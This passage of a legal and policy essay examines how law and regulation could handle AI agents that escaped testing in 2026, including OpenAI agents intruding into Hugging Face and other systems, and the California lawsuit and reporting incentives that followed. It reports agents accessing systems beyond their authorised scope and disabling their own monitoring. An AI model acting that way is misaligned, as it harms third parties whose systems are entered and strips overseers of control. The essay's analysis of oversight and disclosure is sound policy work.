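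The law of state responsibility is stricter about who is responsible for an agent's actions. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is probably better seen as a tool of the military unit that uses it than as an organ, but a government would probably still struggle to escape responsibility by saying that its software had not followed instructions.

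It is harder to determine whether the agent broke international law. Spying between states is not clearly unlawful, and governments disagree about how much harm a cyber operation must cause to violate sovereignty. The United Kingdom has doubted that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. If there was a breach, the responsible state must stop it and make full reparation, which would be hard to do without revealing itself. In practice, the injured state has to find out who was responsible and then bring a claim.

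A 1949 judgment by the International Court of Justice offers some support for a duty to warn. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. A state that knows its own AI agent is out of control in a hospital's network seems to have at least as much reason to give a warning. But no court has applied the case to a cyber operation in this way, and the judgment concerned a danger in the state's own territory.

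### Publishing numbers later

Delayed statistics would give the public some information without exposing a live operation. US intelligence agencies have published yearly figures on their use of surveillance powers since 2014, and the British figures also count errors. Neither set has a separate figure for automated systems that exceed their authority.

A government could publish, after a one-year delay, how many operations involved an AI agent that acted outside its authorized scope, how many of those affected bystanders, how many bystanders received a warning, and how long it took on average to inform overseers. The last figure would be especially useful because a long average wait would reveal a failure of oversight, whatever the purpose of the operations.

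Publishing a low incident count could help an adversary identify an operation. If a country reported one incident in a year when an adversary had found one strange intruder in its own network, the adversary might connect the two. To reduce this risk, the government could publish a range or combine several years' figures. It would also need to say roughly how many operations used agents, just as developers need to report the number of runs alongside their totals.

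## Does fear of punishment discourage reporting?

Fear of punishment probably does discourage reporting, although the clearest evidence comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark promised not to punish pilots and air traffic controllers for most mistakes they reported. Reports from air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Abolishing every penalty would be a mistake, though, because companies also report more when they expect someone to check on them. An AI operator has a lot to fear from reporting, because it may admit an offence, help a victim to sue and attract investigators. If it keeps quiet, the incident may never come out.

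### Whether an agent's intrusion is a crime

Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Withdrawing it would not have ruled out charges, because prosecutors decide whether to bring them. No prosecutor is known to have charged an operator over the incidents of 2026.

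The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also covers damage. In the least serious version of that offence, the damage can be accidental but the access must be intentional. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's servers, and nobody can prosecute an AI model. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter other people's systems, or knew they were doing it.

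The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar. The offender must intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it finds could commit the offence without having a victim in mind. For the more serious offence of impairing a computer, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the offender must still know that the act is unauthorised. An evaluator who honestly believes that all the targets are fictional lacks the knowledge that both offences require.

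This defence is weaker after a warning. An operator that finds its agent in a stranger's network and lets the run continue can no longer say it didn't know. US courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed something was very likely true and took steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's missed alerts in May and June don't obviously meet that test, because failing to pass on a warning is different from taking steps to avoid learning the truth.

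An operator that promptly reports an accidental intrusion therefore has fairly little to fear from these two laws, and concealing the intrusion can be more dangerous. In 2016 intruders took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and kept quiet, although a federal regulator was already investigating its security. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, had no part in the intrusion, but in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony.

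### How a victim could sue

Civil claims are a more realistic worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. Hugging Face would probably meet that threshold easily, but it would have to prove the same intent that a prosecutor would. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, and an operator could cite that rule if a victim blamed a badly built sandbox.

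A negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim must show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. However, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the book wholesaler in the earlier example might not recover the cost of its investigation. A victim with a contract with the operator may do better by suing for breach of contract. People whose personal data an agent copied may have claims under data-protection law.

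Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the claim.

What an operator publishes can affect these cases. American courts generally don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they do admit a company's own statements against it. A claimant could quote OpenAI's account of the alerts it missed but couldn't use its new monitoring system to prove that it had been negligent. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer a blog post about improvements to one about what went wrong.

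### California's lawsuit

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states sent the company a joint letter. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its technical report. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure.

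In its unfair-competition claim, the state mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safely it tests its models and of allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems, according to International Business Times UK. In its public-nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers many people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. The state cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, such as models accessing non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

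California wants a court to change how OpenAI operates, make it return money gained through unfair practices, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, and a million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. A court order could matter more than the money if it restricts how OpenAI tests its models.

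Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies in its opening pages on the company's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The Associated Press reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring, and a research report from the following month that found more capable models are harder to supervise. The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

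California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

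OpenAI's reply also relies on its disclosures. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) listed the technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organisations and the new disclosure framework as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". No court has ruled on the claims.

Other developers could conclude from this that they should avoid counting incidents, because the count may be used in a lawsuit. They could also draw the opposite lesson, that they should disclose everything early, because California objects to what OpenAI left out as well as to what it did. Anthropic published four intrusions in some detail, and no state is known to have sued it over them. That is weak evidence that candour protects developers, since the attack on Hugging Face was much larger and OpenAI had missed several warnings.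 Meta's case better fits Arnold and Llerena's warning about voluntary disclosure, since Meta has said very little and so far seems to have faced less scrutiny than OpenAI.

### Limits on using reports as evidence

Congress tried to reduce companies' fear of punishment when it wrote CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents. Once the law's reporting duty is in force, nobody will be able to sue a company merely for filing a report, or use the report as evidence in court. The protection will also cover drafts and messages written solely to prepare the report. Regulators generally won't be able to punish the company using information they got only from the report. A company that doesn't report can lose much of this protection, because CISA may subpoena it and pass its answers to prosecutors and regulators.

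These limits protect only the report, not the underlying facts. A claimant could still demand the server logs and question the engineers. Under a similar California rule for AI incidents, the Attorney General couldn't have quoted a protected report that listed 80 losses of control, but could have investigated each loss and sued over it. The rule would barely hinder prosecutors, and engineers could write plainly without wondering how each sentence might sound in court.

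California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but doesn't bar their use as evidence. Adding such a bar would be sensible for confidential reports. It shouldn't cover a warning to an affected party, because the wholesaler may need that warning to prove that the security firm's agent was in its database.

Companies in the United States can't use the constitutional right against self-incrimination to avoid a reporting duty, because only individuals have that right. Even individuals can be required to report some information that might incriminate them. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that requires drivers involved in an accident to stop and give their names, although this can help the police charge them. An engineer might still have a right to refuse to write an incriminating report, so the duty to report should fall on the company.

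### Lower penalties for prompt reports

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. It waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 21 days and corrected it, normally within 60 days. A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions can get a 75% reduction in that part. The agency offers neither reduction if a regulator or outsider would have found the violation anyway, if the violation caused serious harm, or if the company keeps repeating it. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

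The table applies the policy to five cases from 2026, assuming that none caused serious harm.

| Incident | How the operator found it | Likely reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own monitoring | Full |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | A search of its records | Full |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | While preparing transcripts for an outside review | 75%, or full if the review counts as an audit |
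| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | After the victim had announced it | None |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | After outside researchers had found it | None |

These results seem about right. The policy would reward Anthropic for searching when no victim had complained. After a summer of incidents, OpenAI could still earn a discount on any that nobody outside the company had noticed, so it would have a reason to keep looking.

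Regulators can also reduce fines at their discretion. In March 2025 the UK's data-protection regulator fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million over a ransomware attack, about half of what it had first proposed, partly because the company had worked closely with the national cybersecurity agency, the police and the health service. Discretion lets a regulator treat each case fairly, but a company deciding whether to report can't know in advance how large a reduction it will get, if any.

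### Penalties for silence

European data-protection authorities already punish late reports. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a penalty of at most $1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty for not reporting may be too small. Suppose a company expects reporting to cost it R in legal fees, lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case it pays R plus a penalty S. Silence then costs 0.2 × (R + S) on average. That exceeds R only if S is more than four times R, so a $1 million penalty makes reporting cheaper than silence only when a report would cost less than $250,000. If the chance of being found out were 50%, the penalty would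 only have to exceed R.

A real company also cares about its reputation and about doing the right thing, so the figures shouldn't be taken literally. But the calculation suggests that legislators can encourage reporting by raising the penalty, reducing what a company loses by reporting, or making discovery more likely, and that the penalty would have to be very large to work alone. None of this helps if the law doesn't require a report, and California's view was that it didn't require one for the Hugging Face breach.

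### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never improperly revealed a reporter's identity.

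The aviation regulator, the FAA, has promised not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they filed a report within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA hasn't found that the person broke its rules in the previous five years. Neither promise covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

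A confidential reporting channel for AI engineers would need to offer a different immunity from one for pilots. Pilots fear losing their licences, but AI engineers don't have licences and are most likely to fear punishment by their employer. Their channel would need a rule against dismissal as well as a neutral body to receive reports. Anonymity would also be a problem because there are so few frontier developers.

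With those changes, an OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board could have sent a short report to an outside body, which might have noticed that two teams were describing the same thing.

The FAA's separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations is a better model for the companies themselves. An airline must report an unintentional violation as soon as it detects it and before the FAA learns of it, stop the violation, and agree on a lasting fix. The FAA then normally closes the case without a fine. The programme doesn't need anonymity, so it would work even with only five or six companies. Airlines must still report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, whether or not they expect leniency.

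### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that they reasonably believe the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

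This protection doesn't cover contractors, so a worker at Irregular who noticed the open internet connection would have had to rely on other laws. An engineer worried about the message board might also have struggled to link it to what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could fill part of that gap, since it protects employees who tell a public body about a suspected breach of any law.

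New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York and Illinois can use general state laws, which protect certain disclosures about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects some people who go public, for example when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger.

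### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on monitoring its models. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the outside investigator. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he replied that talking to METR was his job and that he hadn't received any more details. The researchers' open letter says that Balesni, who was working with other companies to ensure AI models can be monitored, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

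OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information that went beyond what the letter described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They declined to describe the violations because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

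Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and a company is entitled to stop staff from sharing its secrets. But OpenAI's statement doesn't address Korbak's specific point about METR or make clear what OpenAI thinks he should have done differently.

The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the researchers' warning that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at the company. They may be right even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A colleague who knows only that someone lost a job over contacts with METR will probably hesitate to answer METR's next question. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the case by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an outside assessor.

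SB 53's whistleblower section may not protect an employee who gives METR information without permission, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague. An investigator can't learn much from a company's staff if they are afraid to talk, so legislators could extend the protection to employees who talk to any assessor that a developer has invited to investigate an incident.

### Whether duties to disclose work

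Research on data-breach laws gives modest support for compulsory disclosure. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different times at which US states adopted these laws to compare identity-theft complaints made to a federal agency between 2002 and 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), which covered breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017, also found only a slight reduction.

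Disclosure can still be useful even if it reduces identity theft only slightly. Many thieves get personal data in other ways, and some people ignore breach letters. The studies also measure only what happened to consumers, so they leave out whether companies learned from each other's mistakes, which may be the larger benefit of reporting AI incidents.

Many companies still don't report attacks. The FBI secretly had access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, for about seven months until January 2023, so it could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. This is better evidence than most surveys because it doesn't depend on companies admitting that they kept quiet. But it concerns a single gang, and many of those victims may have had no duty to tell the police.

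*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that listed companies disclosed with ones they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% when a withheld attack came to light. The researchers think the difference arises because managers tend to hide the worst attacks, though it could also mean that investors punish concealment. They estimated that companies disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. If AI developers behave similarly, the public will hear first about the incidents that were likely to come out anyway.

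In all these studies the company was mostly the victim of somebody else's crime. Environmental violations are a closer match, because the company that reports a spill usually caused it. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that American facilities were more likely to use the Environmental Protection Agency's discount for self-reporting if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if their state gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Fear of being caught and protection from punishment both seem to have encouraged reporting.

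Denmark made aviation reporting compulsory but gave immunity to people who reported within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. It also made revealing a reporter's identity punishable. The rise in reports that followed is too large to dismiss, though the figures come from a before-and-after comparison, and some of the rise probably reflects a wider definition of what to report.

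An AI agent's intrusion may leave evidence only in the operator's logs and in those of a victim that hasn't checked them. Pollution and aviation incidents are easier for outsiders to detect, because an inspector can visit a factory and a radar recording shows when two aircraft came too close. Immunity would therefore probably bring in fewer reports from AI developers than it did from air traffic controllers in Denmark, unless somebody also inspects the logs.
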